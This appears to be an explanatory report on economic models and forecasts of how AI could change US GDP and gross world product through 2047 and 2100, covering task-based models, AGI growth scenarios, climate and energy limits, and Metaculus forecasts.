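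Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise US GDP by a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, or 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. The US economy would grow by 34 percent over the same decade at its average rate since 1947, about 3 percent a year.

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, but Acemoglu's forecast is small enough for it to suit. The age of his evidence is a bigger problem, because the studies available to him in 2024 tested AI tools from that year or earlier. His estimate rises in proportion to both of its inputs, so if AI affected three times as many tasks and saved twice as much on each, the same method would give a gain six times as large, or roughly 7 to 10 percent. Acemoglu also doubts that anyone yet knows which new tasks generative AI will create for people.

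### Three scenarios for the United States in 2030

Anton Korinek and his co-authors use a similar calculation but let AI improve and spread. They write that their scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them. Korinek heads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026). Anthropic sells AI, so it has a commercial interest in people believing that AI will change the economy.

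The model splits jobs into two groups. AI affects only cognitive occupations, which include management, professional, sales and office work and make up 62 percent of US employment. Without AI, GDP grows by 2 percent a year and reaches about $33.6 trillion in 2030, in 2025 prices. Each scenario sets how much cognitive work AI can do, how often people use it, how much it helps and whether it replaces or assists workers. The task shares in the table weight each task by the pay that goes to people who do it.

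| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI on those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Human work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
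| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP, in 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The substantial scenario shows how the inputs produce the result. Wages make up 60 percent of the economy's costs, AI affects 30 percent of human tasks, and people use it on 40 percent of those. The gain on each use is 0.45 in logarithms, which is the 57 percent in the table. Multiplying the four numbers gives

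0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

so productivity rises by about 3 percent. GDP rises by 8.3 percent because automation also increases the return on capital, which leads to more investment. The capital stock ends up 13.8 percent larger than it would have been without AI, and since capital earns about 40 percent of income, this adds roughly another 5 percent to output.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate that, in mid-2026, AI could help with 14 percent of human tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or about 1.4 percent of all human work. That share must triple in three and a half years for the modest scenario and rise more than twentyfold for the extreme one. Korinek told NPR that AI will have no economic impact if nobody uses it, however capable it is.

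The mid-2026 estimate is uncertain because it relies partly on how people use Claude, which is only one of several AI assistants, and because the usage data date from late 2025.

The 15.4 percent growth rate is for a single year, 2029, when AI's share of human work rises from about 17 percent to 30 percent on the model's S-shaped curves. Growth stays that fast only if AI keeps taking over work at a similar pace. Korinek and colleagues measure growth in logarithms, so 15.4 percent is about 16.6 percent in ordinary annual terms, which would double the economy every 4.5 years.

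The result depends on what AI can do and on how easily the economy can build more capital. In the extreme scenario, the gain in GDP by 2030 falls from 32 to 21 percent if investment responds weakly to higher returns, and rises to 43 percent if investors supply any amount of capital at today's return. The speed at which wages adjust makes less difference, with gains ranging from 29 to 37 percent. The gain is smaller if the pay of cognitive workers falls slowly and more of them lose their jobs instead.

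Korinek and colleagues find that faster research adds very little by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI. In the model, society spends a fixed share of GDP on research, so research grows only as fast as the economy, and ideas build up slowly over decades.

The model also leaves out some of the ways research could speed up automation, so Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the effect of research a likely lower bound. Korinek's 2026 paper with Davidson finds a far larger effect, largely because research can speed up AI progress in its model, while the Anthropic model takes AI progress as given.

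Anthropic asked outside economists to comment on a draft and published some of their unresolved criticisms. Some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data. At least two argued that the model may underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

The company also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how much people will use it. Korinek and colleagues ran each complete set of answers through the model, and the median result was GDP growth of 5.3 percent in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from about 3 to about 10 percent.

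### When machines can do everything

In the Anthropic scenarios, AI does at most 30 percent of human work. Korinek and Suh model automation up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the amount of computation a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot, even though people find it effortless.

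The most complex task that machines can do rises at a constant exponential rate, much as computer chips have improved. How the economy develops depends mainly on how many difficult tasks remain, and Korinek makes the same point in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024). Korinek and Suh simulate four possibilities:

- Business as usual: some tasks are always too complex for machines, which take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 percent a year.
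- Baseline AGI: machines can do every task after 20 years. Growth then settles at 18 percent a year.
- Aggressive AGI: machines can do every task after five years, and fast growth starts earlier.
- Bout of automation: AI takes over many tasks quickly, but a long list of harder ones remains for people.

The 20-year and 5-year timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who estimated in 2023 that AGI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. The model does not represent a particular country, but its economy starts with a typical split of income between workers and capital.

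The 18 percent figure follows from a short formula. Once machines do everything, output grows in the long run at

g = (A − ρ − δ) / η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.18

A is how much a unit of capital produces in a year when it needs no workers. At these values, $100 of machines makes $50 of output a year and loses $10 in value to wear. The parameter ρ is how much savers prefer to spend sooner, and η is how reluctant they are to accept low spending now in return for high spending later.

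The long-run growth rate depends mostly on A, which measures how productive machines are without people. The speed of AI progress is not in the formula for this rate, but it affects when fast growth begins. If A were 0.3, growth would be 8 percent a year, and if it were 1, growth would be 43 percent. Korinek and Suh call their value of 0.5 standard in the literature, but no economy has run without workers, so there is little evidence on what A would be.

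Fast growth in this model also requires people, companies or governments to put most of the new output back into machines. With these numbers, people invest 56 percent of output because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation. If they invested only a quarter, long-run growth would be 2.5 percent a year, about the present rate, even with machines doing all the work.

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is below Davidson's 30 percent threshold because technology stays the same in this version of the model, and machines only build more machines. When Korinek and Suh let machines do research too, growth accelerates until output becomes infinite, as in other models with automated research.

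Scarce natural resources limit growth. If inputs in fixed supply, such as land and minerals, account for a tenth of production and technology does not improve, growth eventually stops. As machines accumulate, each has fewer resources to work with, until building more is no longer worthwhile.

### When growth pays for more AI

In Korinek and Suh's model, automation advances at a fixed pace whatever the economy does. Epoch AI built GATE so that the pace depends on investment, which creates a loop:

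1. The world invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software.
2. This raises "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a dollar buys twice as much computation and algorithms need only half as much to do the same work, the dollar buys four times as much effective compute.
3. Developers use some of it to train more capable AI, which can do more kinds of tasks, and some to run more copies of existing AI, which adds digital workers to the tasks it can already do.
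4. Output rises and pays for more investment.

GATE's forecast for gross world product depends on many values that users choose, including how much computing power full automation needs, how well AI and human tasks can replace one another, and how fast the economy can build new capital. Korinek and colleagues group GATE with models in which AGI accelerates growth, and they compare their own extreme scenario with those models.

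Some of GATE's assumptions probably make its predicted growth too fast. It calculates investment as if a single planner, who knew how AI would develop, chose it for everyone's long-term benefit. Real investors are uncertain about AI and can't collect all the benefits of their research. Optional settings allow for both, and Epoch AI expects uncertainty to moderate investment and automation. GATE also treats computing power as the main limit on what AI can do and leaves out the availability of data, so its forecasts could be too optimistic for tasks with little training data.

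Other assumptions slow growth. GATE includes no technological progress outside AI, makes rapid construction expensive, and can limit computing through energy use and the heat that computers release. Users can also add a resource in fixed supply, such as land.

### Why the remaining human tasks could slow growth

One economist who reviewed Davidson's 2021 report objected that when productivity grows quickly for some goods, spending shifts towards goods whose productivity grows slowly. GDP growth is roughly the average of growth in each sector, weighted by its share of spending, so a sector whose share shrinks, as farming's did, contributes less over time.

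The task formula shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose machines do half the tasks, σ is 0.5, machine output grows by 30 percent a year and human output by 1 percent. Total output grows by 14 percent in the first year, 2.7 percent in the eleventh and 1.1 percent in the twenty-first, when it grows barely faster than human output. By then, machine output is 190 times its starting level, but machine tasks receive less than 1 percent of spending.

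If σ were 1 instead, people would keep spending half their money on machine tasks, and growth would stay at about 15 percent. The objection therefore depends on σ being below 1. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which goes back to a study of three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, and that in 2026 Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assumed an even lower value. Most of this evidence compares different kinds of workers, or workers with machines, so it may not show how well tasks could replace one another in an economy where AI did most of them.

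Jones has worked on both sides of this question. Davidson adapted one of his models for the 2021 report, and Jones co-wrote the Anthropic paper, in which research still depends on physical tasks. Ruan (2026) writes in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* that a 2026 paper by Jones contrasts a future of explosive growth with one limited by bottlenecks.

### How the bottlenecks could shrink

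The main reply to the objection is that it treats the list of human tasks as fixed, whereas Davidson's argument is about AI that also takes over the slow tasks. Trammell and Korinek make a related argument in their review of the field, revised in 2026. According to Ruan, they derive the conditions under which extensive automation changes the way an economy grows.

Partial automation can also raise output more than the earlier example implies, because workers move. Suppose again that machines do half the tasks in unlimited amounts and σ is 0.5. If people stay in their old jobs, output doubles. If the workers whom machines replace join those doing the other half, each remaining human task gets twice as much labour and output quadruples. The limit rises steeply as people keep fewer tasks:

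| Tasks left to people | Maximum output if σ = 0.5 | Maximum output if σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 18 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 316 |

These limits assume that every displaced worker finds work in the remaining tasks. GATE includes two cases, one in which they all do and one in which they all leave the workforce permanently. The actual economy would probably fall in between, since a software engineer would need time to retrain as an electrician.

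Bottlenecks therefore make growth depend on how quickly the remaining human tasks disappear. In Korinek and Suh's model, which also uses a σ of 0.5, output grows at twice the rate at which the share of tasks left to people shrinks. In their business-as-usual scenario, that share shrinks by 1 percent a year and output grows by 2 percent. For output to grow by 10 percent a year, the share would have to shrink by 5 percent a year, halving about every 14 years. The rule holds only up to 18 percent growth, because beyond that the economy cannot build machines fast enough to benefit from quicker automation. It also assumes that people keep investing 56 percent of output.

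If the share of tasks done by people stops shrinking, the growth from automation stops too. Some tasks may stay with people because machines can't do them, and others because society doesn't want machines to. Korinek and Suh give the work of priests, judges and lawmakers as examples of the second kind. Even if people keep these jobs, growth could be very fast until AI has taken over everything else.

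Suppose AI did all cognitive work at almost no cost, people did the other 38 percent of today's human work, and capital stayed as cheap as it is now. In the Anthropic model, by the same arithmetic as in the table, output per worker would reach about seven times what it would have been without AI, or only a little over three times if σ were 0.2.

Under the sevenfold limit, growth at the pace of the extreme scenario could continue for roughly 12 years after 2030 before the economy ran out of cognitive work to automate. If automating all cognitive work took until 2100, it would add an average of about 2.6 percentage points to annual growth between 2025 and 2100. Robots that could do physical work would raise the limit. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their model, which is largely why their scenarios stop in 2030.

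## AI growth scenarios applied to world output through 2100

Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth is for a hypothetical economy, and the Anthropic scenarios cover one country until 2030. Turning such results into gross world product for 2047 or 2100 requires assumptions about when the growth starts, how much of the world shares in it and how long it lasts. Two studies from 2026 include such assumptions. In one, world output per person in 2050 ranges from zero to about 490 times its 2025 level. In the other, it grows by 2.1 or 4.1 percent a year in 2100.

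### Five views of AI as paths for world output

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, argue that AI will be more dangerous if companies develop it in an economy that aims at endless growth. To show how far opinions differ, they convert five published views into paths for world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050, but assign the paths no probabilities. Each path departs from a trend of 2.07 percent annual growth, which they fitted to data for 1950 to 2024.

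- Modest growth: O'Neill and colleagues take Acemoglu's estimate as a gain of 1.25 percent over ten years, or 0.12 points a year, and add it to the trend in every year from 2026.
- Widespread adoption: the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent over ten years. Growth is 2.74 percent from 2026 to 2035 and then returns to the trend.
- Baseline AGI: this uses Korinek and Suh's scenario of full automation after 20 years. Growth rises in a straight line from 2.07 percent in 2026 to 18 percent in 2045 and stays there.
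- Intelligence explosion: Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in 2024 that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more by the end of the decade. The path has 15 percent growth in 2027 and 30 percent from 2028.
- Human extinction: Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Output follows the baseline AGI path until 2030 and drops to zero in 2031.

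The table converts these growth rates into GWP in 2025 dollars at market exchange rates. It uses the same starting level and population growth as the earlier table of OECD and survey projections. O'Neill and colleagues end their paths in 2050, so the last column extends each path at its final growth rate.

| Path | Output per person in 2050 (2025 = 1) | GWP in 2047 | GWP in 2050 | GWP in 2100 if the last rate continues |
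|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend, no AI effect | 1.67 | $220 trillion | $235 trillion | $700 trillion |
| Modest growth | 1.72 | $225 trillion | $240 trillion | $760 trillion |
| Widespread adoption | 1.78 | $235 trillion | $250 trillion | $745 trillion |
| Baseline AGI | 15 | $1,300 trillion | $2,100 trillion | $9 million trillion |
| Intelligence explosion | 490 | $31,000 trillion | $69,000 trillion | $37 billion trillion |
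| Human extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three paths are within 7 percent of one another in 2047. The OECD's slower baseline, which has no separate AI effect, reaches about $205 trillion that year, so switching from one baseline to the other changes the total about as much as Goldman Sachs's AI gain does.

In the "modest" path, O'Neill and colleagues apply Acemoglu's ten-year figure for the United States to the whole world and extend it indefinitely. The gain over the trend therefore grows to 3 percent by 2050 and would reach 9 percent by 2100. Because Goldman Sachs's boost ends in 2035, the modest path would overtake the "widespread adoption" path around 2081, a result that neither original estimate supports.

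### How much the start date decides

On the intelligence explosion path, each year of delay lowers GWP in all later years by 21 percent, and a ten-year delay lowers it by a factor of 11. Aschenbrenner spoke of the end of the decade, and if 30 percent growth began in 2030 instead of 2028, GWP in 2047 would be about $19,000 trillion instead of $31,000 trillion. Even 2030 looks early. The path requires 15 percent growth in 2027, while the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 forecast for that year is 3.4 percent.

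The baseline AGI projection depends just as heavily on how growth changes between 2026 and 2045. O'Neill and colleagues added the assumption that it rises in a straight line. If growth instead stayed at 2.07 percent until machines could do everything in 2045, and then jumped to 18 percent, GWP in 2047 would be about $290 trillion, less than a quarter of the figure in the table. Growth would probably pick up before full automation, so the jump is an extreme case, but both versions have the same automation date and final growth rate.

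Applying one growth rate to the whole world is a smaller problem for the fast paths than it looks. If only a quarter of the world economy, roughly the share of the United States, followed the 30 percent path while the rest stayed on the trend, GWP in 2047 would be about $8,000 trillion, the same as if the whole world had started on that path six years later. For the slow paths, a boost confined to a quarter of the world would be a quarter as large.

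The extinction path differs from Yudkowsky's own forecast. In a 2021 discussion he expected that "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". O'Neill and colleagues instead have growth rise from 2.07 to 5.4 percent between 2026 and 2030, and they chose the 2031 extinction date themselves. If Yudkowsky is right, there will be no warning in growth statistics, and GWP in 2047 will be either fairly ordinary or zero, depending on whether the catastrophe has happened by then.

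O'Neill and colleagues call AI's effect on GDP extremely uncertain. They attribute the spread in forecasts mainly to whether the forecaster expects AGI, which most economists do not. They add that all the low estimates, not only Acemoglu's, consider AI models from around the time of GPT-4 (2023), so the slow-growth scenarios are not upper limits on growth.

### An AI sector in a climate-economy model

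Many climate economists use DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) presents its most recent update. Population and productivity growth are inputs. In the model, output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys part of output.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added an AI sector that employs 0.3 percent of the world's workers and competes with other uses for investment. AI speeds up productivity growth according to

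growth rate of A = g + θ × (y − y₀) × A^(−β)

where A is total factor productivity and g is its growth rate without extra AI. The term y is the AI sector's output, and y₀ is what that output would be if AI investment kept its 2020 share of the economy, 0.31 percent. θ sets the strength of the effect, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. More AI also raises capital's share of income from 30 percent towards a fixed limit.

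Ye and colleagues run the model with two sets of values. One, the ICT-like case, assumes that AI resembles earlier information and communication technology. In this case, they set θ so that AI raises productivity by a total of 0.265 percent by 2030, half of Acemoglu's central estimate, and they limit capital's share to 34 percent. Output per person is then 4 percent higher than without AI by mid-century and 14 percent higher by 2100, before climate damage. Most of that gain is extrapolated, since the evidence covers a decade and the model then raises AI investment to more than 3 percent of output by 2100.

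In the other case, which resembles an industrial revolution, Ye and colleagues chose parameter values that make growth in 2100 about 2.3 times as fast as in DICE. Capital's share of income can rise to 40 percent, so workers would still earn at least 60 percent, whereas Davidson's argument requires almost complete automation.

| Case | Growth per person in 2100 | GWP in 2100 | Emissions in 2100 (tonnes of CO₂) | Warming by 2100 |
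|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICE without extra AI | 1.8% | about $590 trillion | 61.8 billion | 3.4 °C |
| ICT-like AI | 2.1% | about $670 trillion | 76.2 billion | 3.5 °C |
| Industrial-revolution-like AI | 4.1% | about $2,500 trillion | 111.1 billion | 4.2 °C |

The emissions and warming figures assume that climate policy stays weak. The GWP figures are rough estimates from the scenario that limits warming to 2 °C. In that scenario, the industrial-revolution economy spends $93 trillion on cutting emissions in 2100. This is 0.22 times its AI investment, which in turn is 12.7 percent of output, so output is

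93 / 0.22 / 0.127 ≈ $3,300 trillion

in 2019 PPP dollars, or 25 times the model's 2020 output. The same calculation gives about $900 trillion for the ICT-like case. The table converts both to 2025 dollars at market rates and gets the figure without extra AI by removing the 14 percent gain.

A new industrial revolution makes the world economy about four times as large in 2100 as it would otherwise be. O'Neill and colleagues' baseline AGI path passes $2,500 trillion in 2051. The results differ so much because O'Neill and colleagues hold growth at 18 percent, while the other study never lets it rise much above 4 percent.

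### Whether past revolutions are a good guide

The 4.1 percent growth rate is an assumption about AI, because Ye and colleagues chose the model's values to produce growth of about that size. They concede that direct evidence for this case is scarce and describe their value for β as heuristic. Their evidence is how much growth rose in three earlier periods:

| Revolution | What grew | Before, per year | After, per year | Factor | Points added |
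|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, about 1760–1840 | Productivity in England | 0.2% | 0.5% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| Second, about 1870–1914 | World GDP per person | 0.54% | 1.20% | 2.24 | 0.7 |
| Third, after 1970 | World GDP per person | 1.20% | 2.50% | 2.08 | 1.3 |

Multiplying 1.8 percent by these factors gives 3.7 to 4.5 percent. The history could equally suggest that each revolution adds percentage points to growth rather than multiplying it, and adding the same numbers of points to 1.8 percent gives only 2.1 to 3.1 percent. The smallest addition would make the industrial-revolution case identical to the ICT-like case. Philippon's finding that productivity rises by fixed amounts is a reason to take this reading seriously.

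The factor for the third revolution is doubtful because world output in Roodman's series grew more slowly after 1970 than in the two decades before. The 1.20 percent "before" figure matches the "after" figure for the second revolution, so the comparison seems to leave out the fast growth of the 1950s and 1960s. Ye and colleagues apply the first factor to the whole world, though it comes from a single country whose growth took decades to spread.

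The baseline may already include some growth from AI. DICE takes its long-run growth partly from surveys of experts, including specialists in the economics of AI, as Ye and colleagues note. They tried to avoid counting the same growth twice by treating the 2020 share of AI investment as part of the baseline, but nobody knows how much growth from AI those experts assumed.

### Emissions and climate damage

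In the industrial-revolution case, computing adds 40.4 billion tonnes to annual carbon dioxide emissions by 2100 and the larger economy adds another 21.2 billion, while AI cuts emissions from other activities by about 12 billion. In the ICT-like case, computing adds 9.9 billion tonnes and the larger economy adds 12.8 billion, while AI cuts emissions from other activities by about 8 billion.

Damage in DICE rises with the square of warming, from 3.1 percent of output at 3 °C to 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. The 4.2 °C of warming in the industrial-revolution case would therefore reduce output by about 6 percent before any adaptation. Ye and colleagues also assume that AI helps people adapt, for example through better flood warnings, which could eventually remove up to 42 percent of the damage. A 6 percent loss has little effect on a GWP forecast when the economy is four times as large.

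The welfare cost is larger because warming continues after 2100, peaking at 6.9 °C. Ye and colleagues express this cost as the permanent cut in consumption that people would find equally bad, as a percentage of consumption in the smaller economy without extra AI. With weak climate policy, the climate cost of AI is 1.6 percent in the ICT-like case, which cancels about a fifth of AI's benefits, and 23 percent in the industrial-revolution case, which cancels about a quarter. A well-chosen carbon tax reduces these costs to 0.3 and 1 percent, respectively.

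These results depend on a damage formula that Barrage and Nordhaus calibrated for warming of up to 4 °C. They say it is not well suited to higher warming, which the industrial-revolution case reaches before 2100. Ye and colleagues also tried a formula in which warming slows growth itself, by about 0.6 percentage points a year at 3 °C. Under that formula, with weak policy, climate costs exceed the benefit of ICT-like AI and cancel 45 percent of the benefit in the industrial-revolution case.

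### Energy and waste heat

The model that Ye and colleagues use has no separate energy sector, so energy can never run short in it. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate how long energy use could keep growing. If use grows at a continuous rate r, it reaches a fixed ceiling after

t = ln(ceiling / present use) / r

years. The world uses about 633 exajoules a year, and the Earth intercepts about 5.5 million exajoules of sunlight. The logarithm of that ratio is about 9.1, so growth of 3 percent a year reaches the ceiling in about 300 years and growth of 15 percent in 60. Known coal, oil, gas and uranium would last about 115 years at 3 percent and 34 years at 15 percent.

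Nachtrieb and Smith take their 15 percent growth rate from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which was only 1.5 percent of the world total in 2024. Total energy use would not grow that fast until AI dominated it. They expect AI to match all other electricity use by about 2050, though their growth rates imply the late 2050s. Smith works for Blue Origin, a space company with a commercial interest in the conclusion that growth will have to move off the planet.

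Their formula is more useful for testing the fast GWP paths. If each dollar of output kept needing as much energy as it does now, by about 2060 the intelligence explosion path would use all the sunlight the Earth intercepts, and the baseline AGI path would do so by about 2087. If energy per dollar instead fell by 1.5 percent a year, roughly the historical pace, these dates would be only two and six years later, respectively. The 2100 figures for both paths are therefore impossible on Earth unless output becomes almost independent of energy.

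Waste heat could become a problem sooner. All the energy people use ends up as heat, and energy from fusion or fossil fuels adds to what the Earth must radiate into space. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this heat would bring the surface to the boiling point of water, but a much smaller rise would matter. The same radiation law implies about 1 °C of extra warming once energy use from these sources reaches roughly 85 times today's total energy use. Feedbacks such as extra water vapour would probably lower that threshold. If energy use grows in proportion to output, it reaches 85 times today's total around 2043 on the intelligence explosion path and around 2059 on the baseline AGI path. Solar power largely avoids the problem, because the Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

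None of these ceilings is close in the industrial-revolution case. Output in 2100 is about 20 times today's, and even with no gain in energy efficiency, its energy use would equal about 0.2 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For 2047, the harder question is how fast people can build power supplies. Output grows 11-fold in 22 years on the baseline AGI path, whereas world energy use grew about 3.6-fold in the 60 years to 2024.

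## Metaculus forecasts for 2047 and 2100

Metaculus users have given probability forecasts of gross world product in 2047 and 2100, whereas the AI growth paths described so far have no probabilities attached. The median forecast for 2047 is $348 trillion in 2020 dollars, more than three times today's output. For 2100 it is $396,000 trillion, several hundred times the median from Müller, Stock and Watson's historical model.

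### How Metaculus combines forecasts

Metaculus forecasters answer a numerical question with a probability distribution, which they build by combining up to five bell-shaped curves and choosing the weight of each. Someone could put one curve around ordinary growth, another around an AI boom and a third around economic collapse. The 2047 question has a scale from $50 trillion to $100,000 trillion, and forecasters can also put probability outside that range without specifying how far outside.

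Metaculus's "Community Prediction" is the median of its users' forecasts, with more weight given to recent ones. A median limits the influence of any one person. If one forecaster out of 50 predicts a billion times today's output, the average becomes enormous but the median hardly moves. Metaculus expects individual biases to cancel out, as long as the whole group isn't biased in the same way.

Once the answer is known, forecasters receive a score based on the logarithm of the probability they gave it. *Metaculus' Scores FAQ* shows why this rewards honesty. A person who thinks an event is 80 percent likely can expect 28 points for entering 80 percent, but only 21 for entering 90 percent.

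### What growth the two forecasts imply

Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2047* (2020) had 52 forecasters by 23 February 2025. The table splits their combined distribution into bands and shows the average growth needed to reach each band from 2025, when output was about $103 trillion in 2020 dollars.

| Probability | GWP in 2047, 2020 dollars | Average growth per year from 2025 |
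|---|---|---|
| 4.6% | Below $50 trillion | Below −3.2% |
| 20% | $50 trillion to $191 trillion | −3.2% to 2.9% |
| 25% | $191 trillion to $348 trillion | 2.9% to 5.7% |
| 25% | $348 trillion to $1,115 trillion | 5.7% to 11.4% |
| 20% | $1,115 trillion to $100,000 trillion | 11.4% to 37% |
| 5.4% | Above $100,000 trillion | Above 37% |

The lower quartile of the Metaculus forecast is $191 trillion, or about $220 trillion in 2025 dollars. The historical model has the same median, so Metaculus users see only a one-in-four chance that output will be lower than economists' ordinary projections. Their median is about $405 trillion in 2025 dollars, well above the $280 trillion at the top of the Christensen survey's two-in-three range.

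Metaculus forecasters are far more cautious than Roodman, whose model has half of simulated economies reaching infinite output by 2047. The forecasters give a 5.4 percent chance that gross world product will exceed $100,000 trillion.

Metaculus' *What will real Gross World Product be in 2100* (2021) had a median estimate of $396,000 trillion from 27 forecasters on 16 October 2025. If output follows the 2047 and 2100 medians, it grows by 5.7 percent a year until 2047 and then by 14 percent a year until 2100, doubling about every five years in the second period. Output in 2100 would be about $40 million per person per year for a population of ten billion.

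The forecast implies output about 3,800 times its 2025 level, and it is hard to see how the Earth could support this. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's energy figures, an economy of that size would need 44 percent of all the sunlight the Earth intercepts if each dollar of output took as much energy as now, or 14 percent if energy use per dollar fell by 1.5 percent a year. The forecast therefore requires output that depends much less on energy, or an economy that extends beyond the Earth.

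### How ordinary and explosive futures mix

Probably few forecasters expect the economy to grow by a steady 5.7 percent a year until 2047. The median also fits a very different history, with 3 percent growth in every year except for one four-year period in which output doubles:

103 × 1.03¹⁸ × 2 ≈ 351

A four-year doubling of gross world product at any time before 2047 would bring the 2047 total almost exactly to the median forecast of $348 trillion. In September 2025, Metaculus gave a 43 percent chance of a four-year doubling before 2050, according to a forecast listed with Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022). This is consistent with the median if most of the remaining chance of exceeding it comes from growth that is faster than usual but too slow for a four-year doubling.

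The gap between output under ordinary growth and under explosive growth is much wider in 2100 than in 2047, and the median depends heavily on which kind of growth is more likely. In a made-up example, output in 2100 is around $800 trillion if growth stays ordinary, usually within a factor of 2, and around $10 million trillion if growth becomes explosive, usually within a factor of 100.

| Probability of explosive growth | Median GWP in 2100 |
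|---|---|
| 40% | $1,500 trillion |
| 50% | $2,700 trillion |
| 60% | $120,000 trillion |
| 70% | $740,000 trillion |

Raising the probability from 50 to 60 percent makes the median more than 40 times as large. A probability of 66 percent gives a median of about $400,000 trillion, close to the Metaculus estimate. Other assumptions about the explosive futures would change the percentage needed to match that estimate, but the median would always jump at around 50 percent.

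This makes a median estimate from 27 people fragile. If 14 of them expected explosive growth and 13 did not, and each gave a single number, the median would come from the explosive group. If one person in that group switched to the other, the median would fall from perhaps hundreds of thousands of trillions of dollars to a few thousand trillion or less.

The median also doesn't reflect the size of the largest outcomes. For 2047, 5.4 percent of forecasters chose more than $100,000 trillion. Even if they all meant exactly that amount, they would add $5,400 trillion to the average, making it at least 15 times the median.

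The blog post *Metaculus and medians* describes the same problem in a 2022 forecast of monkeypox infections, which had a median of 248,000 and an average of about 1.7 million. Its author suspects that forecasters think carefully about the middle of their distributions and hardly at all about the tails. If so, the average of the GWP forecast would mean little, even though anyone calculating expected gains needs it.

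### Whether the related forecasts agree

Metaculus has many other questions about world output. Different people answered them at different times, so they are a way to check whether the headline forecasts reflect a consistent view.

Thirteen forecasters answered Metaculus' *What will be the Gross World Product* (2022), which covers several years in 2020 dollars. In September 2025, their median forecasts were $102 trillion for 2025, $129 trillion for 2030 and $175 trillion for 2035, as listed beside a question by the Metaculus user RyanBeck, *What will world real GDP growth per capita be* (2022). These must be dollars at market exchange rates, because at purchasing power parity the world already produced $140 trillion in 2020.

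In December 2024, the 38 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will Gross World Product exceed 1 quadrillion USD* gave a median date of April 2076 for output passing $1,000 trillion, with quartiles of September 2056 and March 2100. As long as output keeps rising, a 50 percent chance of passing $1,000 trillion by 2076 is the same as a median of $1,000 trillion in 2076, so this forecast can be placed on the same growth path as the other medians.

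Metaculus also has a question for 2200, *What will real Gross World Product be in 2200*, where the median forecast from 20 people was $1.09 million trillion in December 2024.

| Period | Growth per year between the medians |
|---|---|
| 2025–2030 | 4.8% |
| 2030–2035 | 6.3% |
| 2035–2047 | 5.9% |
| 2047–2076 | 3.7% |
| 2076–2100 | 28% |
| 2100–2200 | 1.0% |

Although different groups made them, the forecasts up to 2047 fit together well. The later forecasts do not, because they imply that growth slows for three decades, rises to 28 percent and then almost stops. Without the 2076 date, the 2047 and 2100 medians would imply that output passes $1,000 trillion in about 2055.

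Part of the disagreement may arise because the title of the $1,000 trillion question specifies US dollars but no price year. In 2020 dollars, reaching that level in 2076 requires real growth of 4.6 percent a year from 2025. In current dollars, it requires only 4.3 percent a year including inflation, less than the 5.0 percent the IMF projects to 2031, so forecasters who thought in current dollars would have been predicting rather slow growth.

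The later end of that distribution is a better fit for the 2100 estimate, which gives a 25 percent chance that output will still be below $1,000 trillion in March 2100. In the made-up mixture, a 66 percent chance of explosive growth results in a 23 percent chance of that outcome.

Forecasts on another question also support a change in growth around the middle of the century. In June 2025, the median of 36 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will the 10-year average Gross World Product growth rate exceed 6%* (2020) was December 2052, though they gave a 20 percent chance to a date after 2170. The median is consistent with the 2047 forecast, in which growth has been just below 6 percent, but not with growth of 3.7 percent from 2047 to 2076.

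### Forecasts for the years after AGI

Two further questions are conditional on the arrival of AGI, and their answers look modest beside the 2100 GWP estimate of $396,000 trillion. In June 2025, 32 forecasters on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) gave a median growth rate of 9.4 percent, with quartiles of 3.9 and 23 percent. Growth at the median rate from 2047 to 2100 would raise GWP from $348 trillion to about $41,000 trillion, a tenth of the 2100 estimate. GWP would reach the full estimate only if growth kept rising after the fifth year.

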